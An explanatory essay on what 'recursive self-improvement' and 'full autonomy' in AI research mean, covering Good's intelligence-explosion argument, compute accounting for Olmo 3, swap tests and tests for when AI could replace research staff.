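# Recursive self-improvement and full autonomy in AI research: what the terms mean and whether theories of intelligence support claims of rapid progress

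## What is the argument that AI could speed up its own improvement?

Recursive self-improvement is a process in which AI systems help make better AI systems, which then help make still better ones. The idea dates from the late 1950s. The argument is that people use their intelligence to design AI, so a machine with enough intelligence could design it too. If every improved machine is also a better designer, each improvement might speed up the next until progress becomes very fast, an outcome known as an intelligence explosion. How plausible this is depends a good deal on what designing an AI system involves.

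### How developers build a model

Today's leading AI systems are built around large language models. These are neural networks, programs whose behavior depends on billions of adjustable numbers called parameters. Developers set up a training process that adjusts these numbers automatically, little by little, until the network performs well. The strongest current models are called frontier models, and their developers publish little about how they make them. The Allen Institute for AI, a nonprofit, publishes far more about its own models. Its Olmo 3 models, with 7 and 32 billion parameters, are smaller than any frontier model but go through much the same stages.

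Researchers start with an idea, such as a change to the network's structure or a different mixture of training text, and try it on small models first because a full-size run is too expensive to waste. They collect and filter data, and have existing models write some of it. They then pretrain the network, which means training it to predict what comes next in an enormous quantity of text. *The Hidden Cost of Thinking* (Morrison, Smith and Strubell, 2026) reports that this run took about 1.05 million GPU-hours for the larger Olmo model (a GPU is the kind of chip that does most of the computation). Two shorter stages follow, one of more training on selected data and one that extends the model to handle longer documents. *Olmo 3* (2025), the technical report on the models, puts these at about a day and a half and about one day.

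Post-training makes the model useful. It imitates good answers, learns from pairs of answers in which one is better, and then learns by trial and error on problems with checkable solutions, a method called reinforcement learning. Developers evaluate versions of the model throughout and keep the ones that do best.

The runs that produce the released models use the smaller part of the computing. Morrison and colleagues counted 8.34 million GPU-hours for Olmo 3, excluding data generation, and only 1.49 million went to final runs. The other 82% went to searches for good settings, comparisons of data recipes and failed runs. *Olmo 3* attributes part of this to the limited theory of post-training, especially of reinforcement learning, which can't predict which settings will work, so the team had to try many.

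Commercial developers seem to spend in a similar pattern. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, estimated that final runs took about 10% of OpenAI's spending on research computing in 2024. They got 12% and 23% for two Chinese companies, Z.ai and MiniMax. (Those are shares of money. Experiments tend to use chips less efficiently than final runs do, so the split in actual calculation is probably less lopsided.)

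AI developers use computing power, or compute, in several ways. Training compute builds a model, experimental compute tests ideas, and inference compute runs a finished model, whether for customers or for the developer's own researchers. These uses can overlap. In reinforcement learning, a model is trained on huge numbers of its own attempted answers, and producing each answer is the same operation as inference. For the 32-billion-parameter Olmo model that reasons at length before it answers, producing these attempts consumed 87% of the energy in its own share of post-training.

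Inference compute is especially important to the argument because models need it to do research work. With more of it, a lab can run more copies of a model or let each copy think for longer. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute going to internal coding inference had grown 100-fold in six months. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites this figure as a sign of how fast this input is changing.

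People are involved in every stage of AI development. In Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (2026), Marina Favaro and Jack Clark divide the work at their company, which makes the Claude models, into engineering and research. Engineering includes writing the code, setting up the infrastructure and overseeing the training. Research means deciding which experiments to run, interpreting the results and choosing what to try next.

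### Algorithmic efficiency, effective compute and elasticity

A model can be better than its predecessor because its developers used more compute or because they used better methods. Algorithmic efficiency measures the methods by how little training compute a developer needs to reach a given level of capability. If reaching a certain test score took 1,000 units of compute last year and takes 250 this year, algorithmic efficiency has risen fourfold. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that the compute needed to predict text as accurately as OpenAI's GPT-2, released in 2019, fell by a factor of 700 between 2019 and 2026, which is roughly 2.5-fold a year. This measure is narrow, because people now want models to do far more than predict text as well as GPT-2 did.

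Effective compute is training compute multiplied by algorithmic efficiency. If a company doubles its training compute and its methods become three times as efficient, it has six times the effective compute. Its new model should be about as good as one built with the old methods and six times the original compute. This calculation is only accurate if a better method helps equally at every scale, which may not be true. Cunningham and colleagues point to evidence that pretraining methods have improved faster for the largest runs than for small ones.

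Algorithmic efficiency matters here because researchers, human or artificial, can raise it without new chips. Elasticity measures how much they raise it for a given effort. It is the percentage change in an output when one input rises by 1% and the others stay fixed. If a laboratory adds 10% more researchers and finds about 5% more improvements a year, the elasticity is about 0.5. If it stays at 0.5, the laboratory has to quadruple its researchers to double the number of improvements it finds each year.

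Elasticities multiply along a chain. If 1% more capable models yield 0.5% more research effort, and 1% more research effort yields 0.5% more improvements, then 1% more capable models yield only 0.25% more improvements. Recursive self-improvement is such a chain closed into a loop, so economists who study it examine these elasticities closely.

### Good's argument

I. J. Good, a British statistician, gave an early version of the argument in a lecture at IBM in December 1958, printed in 1959 as *Speculations on Perceptrons and Other Automata*. He suggested that once somebody had designed a good enough machine, it could design a better one, and an "explosion" would clearly follow. He also guessed that no mechanical brain would be of much use until it was near a "critical size", so the world would pass quickly from having no very good machine to having a great many.

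The version that everyone quotes takes up a few sentences in a long paper, most of it about memory and meaning in the brain: Good's *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965). Good went almost directly from "even better machines" to the explosion. The philosopher David Chalmers later filled in the middle, and Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, is the source for steps 4 and 5 here:

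1. An ultraintelligent machine is, by definition, one that can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any human being, however clever.
2. Designing machines is one of those intellectual activities.
3. So an ultraintelligent machine could design better machines than any human can.
4. If humans designed the ultraintelligent machine, it could therefore design a machine better than itself.
5. That better machine would be a better designer in turn and could repeat the step, as could each of its successors.
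6. So once one ultraintelligent machine exists, an "intelligence explosion" will follow and leave human intelligence far behind.

Good concluded that the first such machine would be the last invention people would ever need to make, provided it was docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control. He thought it more likely than not that someone would build one before 2000. That forecast was wrong, but his argument doesn't depend on the date. It is about what would happen if such a machine existed.

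The conclusion jumps from "could" to "will". Chalmers handles this by setting aside what he calls defeaters: disasters, a lack of inclination to build the next machine, or a deliberate effort to prevent it. That seems fair for an argument about what machines are capable of, but two other gaps are harder to set aside.

### When do machines count as doing the design work?

Good settled this by definition, since a machine that far surpasses people at every intellectual activity can do all the thinking that design requires. Actual systems take over the work piece by piece, so we have to ask how much of it the machine is doing. Good expected a period like this, in which people and machines would achieve their best results in a "symbiotic" relationship, but he did not include it in his argument. This matters for step 4, because if people and earlier AI systems together built the first ultraintelligent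 machine, that machine has to be better at design than the whole team that made it, not just better than unaided humans.

It is also unclear when the recursion would count as having begun. A model might write all the code for its successor while three people decide what the successor should be, or it might make every decision while people only approve the budget. Anthropic describes something closer to the first case, in which Claude carries out well-specified experiments at least as well as skilled people, but humans are still better at choosing goals. The process has not started by a strict standard, but by a loose one it started long ago. John Thickstun, a computer scientist at Cornell, told the Associated Press that developers have for years used one generation of models to help write the code for the next (*Will AI models achieve the ability to improve autonomously?*, Los Angeles Times,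 2026).

Another problem with treating design as purely intellectual work is that it requires experiments. The Olmo team spent over four-fifths of its GPU-hours on trying things out. In the same 1965 paper, Good expected the choice of parameters, and even of the design philosophy, to depend on "speculation, theory, and experiment". A cleverer designer might need fewer experiments, perhaps far fewer, but those would still take chips and time. A claim that machines can do the design work is therefore incomplete unless it specifies what resources they have besides intelligence.

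### Does a better designer produce a proportionally better design?

Even if machines do all the work, an intelligence explosion requires each machine to improve on the last without the improvements getting smaller. Chalmers regards this as the most crucial assumption in the argument. He calls it the proportionality thesis, which says that increases in intelligence always lead to proportionate increases in the capacity to design intelligent systems.

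Whether self-improvement leads to an intelligence explosion depends on how much each generation improves on the last. Suppose the first machine scores 100 on some scale of intelligence. If each generation is 10% better than its maker, the score passes 1,000 at the twenty-fifth generation and keeps rising. In an example of diminishing returns from Chalmers, a 10% gain yields only a 5% gain in the next generation, then 2.5%, and so on, so the score levels off at a little over 121. Every machine in both series is more intelligent than the one that designed it, but only the first series produces an explosion.

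The thesis could fail if returns diminish, if intelligence has a ceiling, or if the more intelligent system is not the better designer. Good offered very little against these possibilities. At most, he remarked that if anyone could build a machine of ordinary human intellect, they could probably build an ultraintelligent one "at double the cost". That would require extremely steep returns, and he gave no evidence for them. Cunningham and colleagues make the corresponding objection in economic terms, arguing that an explosion need not follow if new ideas become harder to find or some other input to research runs short.

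The six steps also include no timescale. Chalmers concludes that the improvement would come "soon" only by adding the premise that the later machines will run on hardware much faster than human brains. Faster thinking would shorten some of the work, but researchers also have to wait for training runs. After the first release of Olmo 3, the team continued its best reinforcement-learning run for another 21 days. A researcher who thought a thousand times faster would have had to wait for it too, unless the extra thinking led to a way to shorten the run.

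### Why the question became practical in 2026

For half a century the argument could hardly be tested, because machines contributed little to AI research. By 2026 AI companies were reporting that this had changed. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) reported that in May Jack Clark, a cofounder of Anthropic, put the chance that an AI model will fully train its own successor by the end of 2028 at more than 60%. In June Anthropic reported, among other internal figures, that Claude now wrote more than 80% of the code the company merged. Anthropic was preparing to go public at the time, Fortune (2026) noted, and was urging an industry-wide pause. OpenAI announced an automated "research intern" in September and aims to have an automated researcher by March 2028. The leading companies do not agree on what recursive self-improvement means.

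Investors, governments and the public now have to judge such statements, which raises two questions. First, how must "recursive self-improvement" and "full autonomy" (AI doing all AI research with no human contribution) be defined so that an outsider could check whether either has occurred? Second, does any account of how intelligence grows support the claim that automated research would bring very rapid progress? These accounts include ways of measuring intelligence, formulas linking performance to compute, philosophical arguments and models of economic growth.

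## What does "recursive self-improvement" mean?

AI companies disagree mainly about how much the AI has to do for the process to count as recursive self-improvement. The Los Angeles Times found that some include any feedback from AI into the improvement of models, while others include only AI that improves models fully autonomously.

The wider literature is no tidier. Cunningham (2026), in *Definitions of Recursive Self-Improvement*, collected the terms that 28 publications have used since Good's 1965 paper, and found that most of them never caught on with anyone but the people who coined them. "Recursive self-improvement" did catch on, but its users have required at least five different things:

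1. AI takes part in making better AI.
2. The AI also gets better at making better AI.
3. AI does all of the work, and people are no longer needed.
4. Progress keeps speeding up even though nobody adds researchers or compute.
5. Capability reaches infinity at a definite date.

These don't have to happen in order. AI could do all of the research without progress speeding up, and progress could speed up while people still did part of it.

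### AI takes part in making better AI

Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, uses "recursive self-improvement" very broadly. The term covers everything from humans doing almost all of the work to AI doing all of it. The AI may edit its own files or build an entirely new system, and the gains may explode, speed up progress by a fixed factor, or fizzle out. Ord uses the term this way because he wants to study the mathematics of all these outcomes without ruling any out at the start.

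The word "self" causes some confusion, because a model that helps build its successor is not, strictly, improving itself. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) uses the word to mean only that the process feeds back into itself. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) likewise allows the loop to run through AI agents, people, automated tests and computers, so no single program has to rewrite its own code.

Other definitions of this kind are a little stricter. *From Existing Methods to New Research Ideas* (2026) requires the system to help modify itself, keep the modifications, and use the modified version for further improvement. A chatbot that corrects one answer and then forgets the correction doesn't qualify. In a 2007 talk that Cunningham quotes, the computer scientist Stephen Omohundro defined a self-improving AI as one that understands its own behavior and can change itself for the better. He didn't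 require it to become better at making such changes.

All of these definitions are too easy to satisfy. Blacksmiths, for example, use hammers to make better hammers. Cunningham and colleagues point out that almost any technology since the dawn of humanity has contributed to its own improvement. They call this a feedback loop, and add that AI has had such loops for a long time. An outsider can easily observe recursive self-improvement in this sense, but learns very little from it about how fast AI will progress.

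### The AI gets better at improving

Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on AI risk, popularized the term in the 2000s and used it to mean something more demanding, a "seed AI" designed to understand and modify itself and to improve recursively. As Zhang, Yuan and Zhang explain in *Self-Referential Introspection in Large Language Models* (2026), such an AI gets better at improving itself, whereas an ordinary learning system only gets better at its tasks. Yudkowsky expected true recursion only after the AI reached a significant level of general intelligence.

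Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist, made the same distinction in *From Seed AI to Technological Singularity via Recursively Self-Improving Software* (2015). Some programs, such as viruses that change their code to escape detection, modify themselves without getting better at anything. Programs with weak self-improvement get better but keep the same method. Strong self-improvement, the only kind he calls recursive, can repeatedly replace the method with a completely different one.

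A fixed improvement procedure raises an AI's test score if it runs for longer, so a rising score isn't enough to show that the AI has become better at improving. Chen, Zhu and Zheng (2026), in *Auditing the Product, Not the Recursion*, describe a more direct check called the swap test. After an AI system has been through, say, ten rounds of improvement, researchers apply the procedures from rounds one and ten to separate copies of the same starting system, with the same budget for each. They then test the two resulting systems on tasks not used in development. If the later procedure produces the better system, the improvement procedure itself has improved.

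Few researchers have done this. Chen, Zhu and Zheng read 114 studies, 90 of which described their own systems as recursively self-improving. Of those 90, 26 claimed a better improvement procedure. Twenty-three of the 26 reported some relevant comparison, but only 4 used the same starting point and a matched budget. So recursive self-improvement in this sense can be observed, at least in small systems. A frontier laboratory could try something similar by giving its old and new models to comparable teams, though it would have to use scarce compute to repeat work.

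### People are no longer needed

Favaro and Clark's essay for Anthropic uses "recursive self-improvement" only for an AI system "capable of fully autonomously designing and developing its own successor". This is the strictest definition in common use among AI companies, and no system has yet met it.

The definition mentions only one successor, so an AI that built a single better model and then could make no further progress would satisfy it, even though that process would not be very recursive. The definition is also about what the system can do, so a company could have such a system and still keep people in charge of the work. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish between being able to automate AI research and actually doing so. They call AI research automatable when AI can autonomously make improvements at least equivalent to those of human researchers at equal cost, and they note that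 companies might still employ the researchers.

Clark uses the term in two ways. In his June 2026 newsletter, which Cunningham quotes, he distinguished a "maximalist" version, in which an AI system is smart enough to design its successor autonomously, from a "prosaic" one, in which AI laboratories become more productive and the gains compound. His forecast for 2028 refers to the maximalist version. Evidence that Anthropic's engineers are getting faster directly supports the prosaic version, but only indirectly supports the maximalist one.

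*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* offers a compromise term, "autonomous recursive self-improvement", in which AI does much of the work of producing, evaluating and installing successive improvements with limited human direction. Anyone who uses the term has to specify how much of the work people still do, and where. The same rule seems sensible for the stricter definitions, because "fully autonomous" can mean that nobody writes code, that nobody chooses experiments or that nobody approves the final model.

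### Progress speeds up without more people or compute

Cunningham and colleagues consider the term "recursive self-improvement" too muddled to use as a technical concept. They instead analyze self-sustaining acceleration, in which AI is enough to make AI progress accelerate even if outside inputs, such as human labor and training compute, don't grow. More precisely, the technology's growth rate must rise with its level when those inputs are held fixed.

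Holding inputs fixed matters because AI companies keep hiring people and buying chips. If a company doubles its compute and its models improve faster, the extra chips may explain the whole difference. Clark's prosaic version doesn't hold inputs fixed, so a laboratory could satisfy it without having a self-sustaining acceleration. The stricter version can't be observed directly, because no leading company is going to freeze its budget. Researchers have to estimate how much of the progress came from each input.

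In their table of definitions, Cunningham and colleagues define "intelligence explosion" as AI capabilities going to infinity in finite time. Good used the phrase to mean only that machines would leave human intelligence far behind. Ord treats reaching infinity in finite time, called a finite-time singularity, as a property of some mathematical models, and doubts that anyone in the field expects it to happen literally. Growth can also be faster than any exponential without having a singularity. An observer could at most find that a curve with a singularity fitted the data for a while.

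Some definitions of recursive self-improvement include its outcome. Davidson and other economists, in a 2026 paper that Cunningham quotes, describe it as creating a feedback loop that leads to an intelligence explosion and rapid economic growth. Under that definition, a process that didn't cause an explosion wouldn't count as recursive self-improvement, so it makes no sense to ask whether recursive self-improvement will cause one. The philosopher Nick Bostrom wrote more carefully in 2014 that the process might continue long enough to result in an intelligence explosion.

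### A fully automated laboratory can slow down

An AI laboratory could fully satisfy Favaro and Clark's definition even as its rate of progress dwindles. In a hypothetical laboratory with no human staff, AI has every idea, runs every experiment and trains every new model, on a fixed stock of chips. Algorithmic efficiency at first grows by 40% a year, but good ideas get harder to find, and the growth rate halves each time efficiency quadruples. It falls to 20% a year after the first quadrupling and 10% after the second.

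Now imagine a laboratory with 200 researchers, who choose every experiment and judge every result while AI does the rest. The staff and the stock of chips stay the same. Efficiency again starts out growing by 40% a year, but better models let the researchers get more done, so each doubling of efficiency raises the growth rate by a quarter, first to 50% and then to about 62%. This laboratory has a self-sustaining acceleration, even though the work would stop if the researchers all left.

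The acceleration might not last, because the human part of the work could eventually slow down everything else. Cunningham and colleagues accept that an acceleration can sustain itself for a time and then stop, and they think even a temporary one would be notable.

The figures in both examples are made up, but in its essay Anthropic describes a real situation like the laboratory with researchers. It argues that even if Claude never learns to choose good research problems, each person can steer far more work than before, which implies compounding acceleration. But Anthropic's inputs are not fixed, so we can't conclude from its experience that the acceleration sustains itself.

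*Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) models the loop in this broader sense, as a whole system of AI research that may include people. The loop's strength depends on how much of a gain in AI capability carries through the development process into research productivity. The paper also accounts for how quickly further improvements get harder and how long a better AI model takes to speed up research. A very autonomous model in a badly organized laboratory could therefore form a weaker loop than a less autonomous model in a well-organized laboratory.

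### Three cases

A compiler is a program that translates code written by people into instructions that a computer can run. Since a compiler is itself a program, it can compile itself. An AI agent is a language model that works in a loop with tools, such as a code editor, and some agents can rewrite their own instructions and tools. The remaining case is a laboratory like Anthropic, whose model writes most of its code. They come out very differently:

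| Requirement | Compiler that compiles itself | Agent that rewrites its prompts and tools | Laboratory whose model writes most of its code |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI takes part | Yes, if a compiler counts as AI | Yes | Yes |
| It gets better at improving | No | Possibly | Probably, if the laboratory is the thing that improves |
| People are not needed | Only for the compiling | Only within limits that people set | No |
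| Progress speeds up with inputs fixed | No | No good evidence | Unknown, because the inputs are growing |
| Capability reaches infinity | No | No | No |

*From Seed AI to Technological Singularity via Recursively Self-Improving Software* suggests that the compiler would gain perhaps 20% in efficiency the first time it compiles itself, 3% the second time, and nothing after a few more rounds. The compiler runs faster, but it still applies the same rules for making code efficient, and soon there is nothing left for them to change. In a swap test, the old and new versions would produce the same program from the same source code, but the new one would finish sooner.

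*Evolutionary Safety of Recursive Self-Improving AI* (2026) discusses a coding agent that revises its own control code and scores better on benchmarks as a result. This case is harder to judge because the agent may have improved the tools it uses for its tasks, the procedure it uses to find improvements, or both. Whether this counts as recursive depends on how the revisions affect later rounds of revision, which can't be determined from the benchmark scores. Zhang and colleagues note that agents of this type still rely on benchmarks and success criteria that people designed, and that gains from loops in which a model criticizes its own answers tend to level off after a few rounds. They conclude that no deployed system has convincingly achieved strong self-improvement.

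Whether an AI laboratory's work counts as recursive self-improvement depends on whether the "self" is the model alone or the whole laboratory. If a newer Claude helps the same team build the next one faster, the laboratory has become better at improving its models, even though no model has rewritten itself. The share of code that the model writes is a poor measure of this, because it could write all the code for a research program that made no progress.

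### Can self-reference draw the line?

Zhang and colleagues try to replace these judgments with a mathematical condition. They start from the mathematician John von Neumann's idea that machines below a critical complexity could build only simpler machines, while those above it could build machines at least as complex as themselves. His self-copying machine needed a complete description of itself, and they propose that self-improving AI needs something similar.

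Their main tool is Kleene's second recursion theorem, a standard result about computer programs. Let $f$ be any fully mechanical procedure that turns one program into another. The theorem guarantees that there is some program $e$ that behaves exactly like the program $f(e)$:

$$\varphi_e \simeq \varphi_{f(e)}$$

This means a programmer can write a program as though it had access to its own source code. The paper applies this to a procedure that simulates a program for a limited number of steps, scores the result and edits the program to raise the score. The theorem then gives a program that applies this procedure to its own code. That program outputs a revised version of itself, which can do the same.

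They conjecture that a system can keep modifying itself recursively without human help only if it begins with this kind of structure. To connect the theory to real systems, they list four abilities a system should have: modeling its own workings, using the model to predict its behavior, comparing the predictions with what happens, and modifying itself accordingly. Current language models, which they call "quasi-introspective", have these abilities only in part.

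Researchers can test some of this, for example by asking a model to predict its own answers. But the theorem shows only that suitable programs exist, and a program can have the right structure and still make itself worse. The paper also proves that no general method can decide whether a modification is an improvement. The condition also fits AI laboratories poorly. A model that writes training code for its successor needs to know how training works, but it isn't obvious why it should have to simulate itself. Applying the condition to the laboratory as a whole doesn't help, because most laboratories already have a description of themselves in their code and training records. The condition may matter for a program that edits itself in isolation, but an outsider can't use it to tell when AI research has become recursive.

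### Can anyone observe the levels?

Two other schemes classify what developers actually do. *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026) surveys 1,250 papers from 2024 to 2026 and sorts them by what the system improves and who checks the improvement. The system may improve its behavior while in use, its training, how it judges results, or the research process. A person may review every change, audit the outcomes of automatic tests, or play no part in the checking.

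The survey's most useful addition is a distinction based on who decides what "better" means. In bounded self-refinement, a system improves against a fixed outside standard, such as a set of tests. In open-ended recursive self-improvement, it also changes the standard or the process it uses to improve. Nearly all of the papers describe bounded self-refinement, usually with a person auditing the outcomes. A-Evolve-Training ran the post-training of a 30-billion-parameter model for four rounds over several weeks without human intervention, and came 8th out of roughly 4,000 on a public leaderboard. It was still bounded, because people had chosen the objective and the range of changes it could try.

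An outsider with access to a system's records could place it on both axes, because the records would show what changed and who approved it. But the scheme doesn't record how one round of improvement affects the next, which is what makes improvement recursive. Chen, Wang and Qu acknowledge this gap and know of no measurement in the papers they reviewed that would fill it. Their counts are also rough, because they sorted most of the papers by keyword rules, and the papers cover AI companies' own practice only as far as the companies choose to publish it.

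The second scheme is a five-level scale in *The Last AI Built by Humans*, a September 2026 paper by researchers from ByteDance, Tsinghua University, the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory and other institutions. According to CNA's *Chinese researchers map out five-stage plan for AI to improve*, an AI at the first level carries out improvement procedures that engineers designed. As it moves up the scale, it decides how to upgrade itself and, later, what new information or experience it needs. At the top level it keeps refining the methods for improving AI. At every level, improvements have to last beyond a single task and pass to successor systems.

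This scale is more informative than a simple yes or no, and records of who made each decision would help an outsider place a system on it. But it combines how much the AI decides with whether it works on the improvement process, and these can vary independently. An AI could discover a better training method while people made all the other decisions. It could also make every decision itself, but make them badly. *Recursive Self-Improvement in Physical AI* (2026) accordingly treats the scale's levels of autonomy as separate from the strength of the evidence that anything has improved. The paper proposes a protocol for getting that evidence, which Chen, Zhu and Zheng describe as including repeated runs, protected test tasks and a version of the swap test.

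Peter Bentley, a computer scientist at University College London, objected in Live Science's *Could AI ever build itself?* that self-improving programs have existed for decades. He said real recursive self-improvement would require an AI to improve its own training and hardware and test itself exhaustively in the real world. The long history of self-improving programs is a good reason not to be impressed by the lower levels, but Bentley's standard is stricter than most. A laboratory could speed up its research considerably using chips that other people designed.

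Kayla Blomquist, an AI researcher at Oxford, raised a different problem in the same article. The paper describes a gradual handover of responsibility, so there may never be an obvious "last" model built by humans. Any date for it would depend on which remaining human contributions one ignored.

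## What would full autonomy in AI research require?

Full autonomy in the literal sense may never happen, because someone will still have to sign electricity contracts or replace failed chips. Outsiders therefore need a way to judge how much the remaining human work matters. Some researchers try to estimate how much progress would slow if the people left, while others compare the AI with the workers it would replace.

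### What happens if the people leave?

In January 2026, Ajeya Cotra, a forecaster at the AI evaluation nonprofit METR, proposed a test for full automation on her blog, Planned Obsolescence. By her test, AI research is fully automated, or nearly so, if the leading AI company could fire all its technical staff and its progress on relevant benchmarks would slow by less than 25%. Cotra calls the threshold "pretty arbitrary".

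In April she described three milestones, also on Planned Obsolescence, that could apply to any industry:

- AI reaches adequacy when it can make any progress at all without people, however slowly.
- It reaches parity when removing the AI would slow progress more than removing the people would.
- It reaches supremacy when removing the people would speed progress up.

Farming has not reached adequacy, because without people its machines would stand idle and yields would fall by 100%. Cotra guesses that without tractors and other machines, yields would fall by well over 90%. The two losses add up to more than 100% because farmers and machines depend on each other. Chess has passed supremacy, because computers playing alone now beat teams of people and computers.

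In April, Cotra thought that an AI research laboratory staffed only by AI agents would probably get stuck and stop making progress within weeks. But she also thought that tens of thousands of agents might eventually advance the field a little, even while writing a lot of terrible code, and that nobody would know because no company would bother to hand over its research to barely adequate AI.

Two hypothetical laboratories show how these tests can give conflicting results. In both, people and AI together make 100 units of progress a year on some agreed measure. Laboratory A would make 80 units without its people and 20 without its AI. Laboratory B would make 5 without its people and 2 without its AI. In the table, $T$ is progress together, $M$ is progress by machines alone and $H$ is progress by humans alone.

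| Test | Condition | Laboratory A | Laboratory B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adequacy | $M > 0$ | Passes | Passes |
| Parity | $M > H$ | Passes (80 against 20) | Passes (5 against 2) |
| Firing the technical staff | $M > 0.75\,T$ | Passes (80 against 75) | Fails (5 against 75) |
| Supremacy | $M > T$ | Fails (80 against 100) | Fails (5 against 100) |

Laboratory B would lose 95% of its progress if its researchers left, but it still reaches parity because it would lose 98% without its AI. The company could truthfully announce that its AI now mattered more than its researchers, but most readers would wrongly take this to mean that the researchers were no longer essential.

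Laboratory A is much closer to people's idea of full autonomy, but its staff still raise its progress from 80 to 100, so the company might well keep them. Firing them would make the laboratory "fully automated" but slow its progress by a fifth.

Cotra describes her 25% test as somewhat more demanding than parity. That is true for these two laboratories, but not necessarily in general. A third laboratory might make 80 without its people and 90 without its AI, perhaps because either workforce alone could come up with enough good experiments to keep the chips in use. It would pass the 25% test but fail parity.

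The figure for progress "without AI" is also hard to determine, because it depends on which AI systems are removed. *When AI Builds AI* (Toner, Beers and colleagues, 2026), a report on an expert workshop at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, describes how developers use language models on a massive scale to filter training data and grade answers. If those models are removed too, some current training methods might not work. Progress without AI would then be close to zero, and a barely adequate AI would already have reached parity. If only the agents that do work the staff used to do are removed, parity is much harder to reach.

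Kokotajlo and Lifland (2025) deal with a similar problem by choosing a cutoff date in *Takeoff Forecast*, which is part of AI 2027, a detailed scenario of rapid AI progress. They measure how many weeks of work without post-2024 AI would equal one week with it. Older models are available in both cases.

### Can AI do a researcher's job?

Other definitions are based on which workers AI could replace. In *Will AI R&D Automation cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, Eth and Davidson (2025) use the term ASARA ("AI Systems for AI R&D Automation") for systems that could substitute for any remote research worker at the companies advancing the frontier. The definition covers all the work that researchers do at a computer, but it doesn't specify how fast the AI must be or how many copies a company must be able to run. Eth and Davidson argue separately that companies could soon run vastly more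 automated researchers than there are leading human researchers.

A later definition of ASARA, by Davidson and Tom Houlden, includes numbers. As Cunningham quotes it, the AI must be able to replace each researcher with 30 equally capable systems, each thinking 30 times as fast as a person. For a company with 200 researchers, that means 6,000 AI researchers doing as much thinking as 180,000 people. A company that could only replace its researchers one for one, at human speed, would have ASARA under Eth and Davidson's definition but would fall short of the later one by a factor of 900.

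Kokotajlo and Lifland set similar numerical requirements for their "superhuman AI researcher". It must do the job of the best human AI researcher 30 times faster, and the company must be able to run 30 times as many copies of it as it has human researchers, using only 5% of its compute. It must also match other top researchers with different skills. For the coding part of the job, they define "30 times faster" by how quickly it finishes tasks, including any wait for experiments, regardless of how fast it thinks.

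The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025), which revised that forecast, kept the name but dropped both figures of 30. It splits the job into coding and research taste, which is judgement about what to try and how to interpret the results. For coding, AI working alone on 5% of the compute must be as productive as human coders working without AI. For research taste, AI using 1% of the compute must do as well as a staff in which everyone is as good as the best researcher. Both comparisons are for an AI placed in a present-day laboratory.

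The project describes this system as one that makes all human researchers obsolete. The coding condition doesn't guarantee that because, like parity, it compares AI alone with people alone. In laboratory B, AI wins that comparison, but a mixed team does twenty times better. The project could reply that once AI matches the best people at both coding and taste, people have nothing left to add. That is plausible if the two skills cover the whole job, but they may not cover the supply of data, which the model doesn't treat as a separate bottleneck.

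Clark (2026) sets a much looser standard in *Automating AI Research*. "No-human-involved" research, the subject of his forecast for 2028, requires an AI system that "could plausibly autonomously build its own successor". Clark doesn't think AI can yet invent radical new ideas, but he argues that it may not need to, because most progress comes from scaling up a system that works, seeing what breaks and fixing it. Even a fairly uncreative AI could therefore improve itself, though more slowly than a creative one.

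If he is right, a laboratory could meet Clark's standard even if its AI made only a tenth as much progress alone as it did with people, which would fail Cotra's 25% test by a wide margin. Two forecasters who expect exactly the same events could therefore give very different dates for "full automation" because they use different standards.

Cunningham and colleagues' definition of automatable research also depends on cost. Suppose ten researchers cost $10 million a year and AI could do equivalent work for $12 million. The work is not automatable under this definition, but it would become so if inference got 20% cheaper, even if the AI's abilities stayed the same. The definition is therefore useful for predicting when companies will want to replace people, but less useful for judging what AI can do. A rich company might pay the extra $2 million to get its results sooner, even though the work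 doesn't count as automatable.

### What a definition has to specify

Small differences in wording can decide whether AI is judged to have reached a milestone. In October 2026 FutureSearch, a forecasting company, put the chance of one automation milestone at 43%. Much of the doubt was about whether a particular announcement met the milestone's terms, which required a system "described as 'autonomous'". A usable definition has to specify at least eight things. Laboratory A passes the 25% test by only five points, so specifying them differently could change its result.

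The baseline comes first because it can reverse the result. Cotra compares AI alone with people and AI together, so laboratory B scores 5 out of 100. The AI Futures Project compares AI coders with people who have no AI, and by that kind of comparison B's AI is two and a half times as good as its staff. The date of the baseline matters too. Suppose better models let laboratory A make 200 next year with its people and 120 without them. Its AI has become 50% more productive, but A now fails the 25% test because it needs 150 to pass.

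The time window matters because experiments already running will finish after a laboratory's staff leave, and a half-trained model will go on improving, so almost any laboratory would look autonomous for a week. A long window gives new problems time to appear. Toner and colleagues describe an "expanding pie", in which researchers keep finding that further progress needs a contribution AI can't yet make. If such problems slowed laboratory A's AI by a quarter every three months, its annual rate of progress would be 80, then 60, 45 and 34. A would pass a three-month test but fail a one-year test, because its average over the year would be about 55.

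But a sudden test could be unfair to the AI, since experienced staff know a lot that nobody has written down. For a milestone about remote jobs in general, the AI Futures Project gives the AI three months to prepare. A similar preparation period would make sense here.

Definitions based on a worker need a limit on compute. Otherwise, a company could qualify by running one brilliant but extremely slow AI on all its chips. A removal test doesn't need that limit as long as the total stock of chips stays fixed, because chips that the AI researchers use are then unavailable for experiments, which shows up as slower progress.

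The total has to include the money the company saves on salaries. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that researchers' pay was about a third of the cost of training models. If nearly all the rest goes to compute, a company that fired its researchers and spent their pay on chips could have about 50% more compute. A laboratory whose AI made only 70 on the original chips might reach 76 with the extra chips and pass.

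AI developers also pay outside contractors to write problems, demonstrate solutions and grade answers, and a test that removes only "technical staff" leaves those contractors in place. If laboratory A makes 80 with 3,000 contractors and 30 without them, it is hard to call it autonomous. Removing everything that people have ever written would be just as unreasonable, because human researchers depend on that too. A sensible test would allow data that existed when it began and exclude human work that the company orders afterwards. Conversations with customers are harder to classify, because they contain a lot of human feedback but the company would collect them anyway.

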